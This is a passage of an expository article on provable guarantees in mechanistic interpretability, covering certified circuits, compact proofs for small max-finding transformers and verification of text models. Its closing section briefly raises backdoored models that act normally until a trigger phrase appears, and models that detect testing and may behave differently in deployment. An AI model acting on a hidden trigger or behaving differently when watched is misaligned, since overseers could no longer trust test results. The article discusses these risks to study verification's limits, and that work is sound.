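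The largest gains in accuracy came from ResNet-101, an image classifier. On a set of photographs chosen because such classifiers misclassify them, the full model was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was for one class, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. The certified circuits were wrong on 6% of the photographs and the model on 93%, so the circuits can reproduce at most about 6% of the model's errors. They may capture what the model has learned about crocodiles, but they do not describe how it processes the photographs it misclassifies.

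### Why neither guarantee implies the other

A toy network from Hadad and colleagues can show that the two guarantees are independent. The network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines its components' outputs by exclusive or ($\oplus$). Its final output always equals $x_2$. The three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. The first component alone matches the network on every input. So do the other two together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$.

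A search could return the first of these circuits when it has an even number of examples and the second when it has an odd number. Every circuit it returned would match the network perfectly, but removing a single example would change the circuit. Another search could always return just the component for $x_1$. Changing the examples would never affect its result, but the circuit would be wrong on half of the inputs.

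A stable search is therefore no evidence that the circuit it finds works on new inputs. Even if a proof shows that the circuit does, other circuits may work on them too.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

A third approach uses an explanation as a step in a proof about the model itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends far more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

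There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can establish a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This is a valid proof and requires no understanding of the model, but it is very long. A *compact proof* uses an explanation of the model to avoid most of that computation.

For example, the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. Gross and colleagues use this to show that some lists need no separate check. If a model is right whenever the largest and last numbers appear with copies of just one other number, it is also right when several of those other numbers appear together. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on each number's size.

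| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only a run on every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate routes through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The routes and how attention varies with size | 2 million | 70.2% |

Every proof assumes that the parts of the model the explanation does not cover take their worst possible values. Ordinary ablation uses typical values, so it cannot rule out a bad case. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models that the explanation fitted more closely. Proof length and guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used together to measure how good an explanation is.

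The guarantee covers every possible input list, unlike the proofs for vision networks, but it concerns only average accuracy. The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy counts a list as an error whenever it can't show that the model gets it right, although the models get fewer than one list in a thousand wrong. It therefore doesn't explain what causes the real errors.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained parts of a model add up. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying several matrices separately left only a little unexplained in each. But if these remainders combined in the worst possible way, the error would be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

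Later work has applied the method to harder cases. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks that combine elements of mathematical groups. The paper's new explanation gave higher guaranteed accuracy from shorter proofs than earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof for an MLP layer that earlier work on modular addition had left unexplained.

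*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate such proofs automatically for language models. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds for individual MLP layers but none for the full model. Part of the error comes from features that interact within a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions made each neuron much more dominated by a single feature.

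### Proofs about text

Regions defined by numerical distance suit images better than text, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but no prompt is a small distance from "Courtney gave a bone to". One alternative is to list the prompts that a proof covers.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a model the size of GPT-2 small, on the task of closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Ordinary circuit searches had come close but failed on new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, one circuit answered correctly on every prompt used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

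Somani therefore rebuilt part of the model, removing its normalisation steps and replacing a selected attention head with a short program. A three-edge circuit then provably chose the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts. Its choice stayed the same when every number in its final state changed by up to 0.01.

The first of these results needs no formal proof, since someone could run the 1,280 prompts. The second covers infinitely many internal states, but no new sentences. A solver also found an input outside the list that makes the circuit fail. The proof also does not describe the original model, which still chose correctly on 1,256 of the prompts after Somani removed the two heads originally selected for the circuit.

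In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) propose building regions from synonyms. For each word, the region contains the vectors of its synonyms and every point between them. This covers all combinations of synonyms without listing them, but it also includes many points that correspond to no word.

Researchers in one study wanted to prove that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction stays close to GPT-2's activations. The verifier could not follow a region of activations through the whole model, so they built a separate region at each layer from the model's activations on sampled paraphrases. The proofs therefore cover single layers and may miss paraphrases outside the sample.

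Retraining the autoencoder for one layer cut the proof's upper bound on the error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. This may be partly because the model itself is sensitive to small changes in its input. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time. An explanation that stayed the same in those cases could miss a real change in the model.

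*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verified circuits both still work only on small models.

### Inputs outside the region

People can check whether a new input is inside a region without knowing the right answer for that input, but few new inputs will be inside one. Another person's handwritten 7 differs from the sampled one by far more than 0.01 in many pixels, so the proof for digits doesn't apply to it.

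Even a proof that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on every ordinary IOI prompt would not cover sentences that repeat both names, where the connections missing from the circuit begin to matter. Similarly, a model with a hidden trigger can behave normally on all ordinary inputs and change its behaviour only when a particular phrase appears.

It may also be hard to tell which inputs are ordinary for a model. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so test inputs may differ from inputs in deployment in a way that matters. A proof that covers only test prompts could not rule out that models use different circuits in deployment, though their ability to detect tests does not show that they do.
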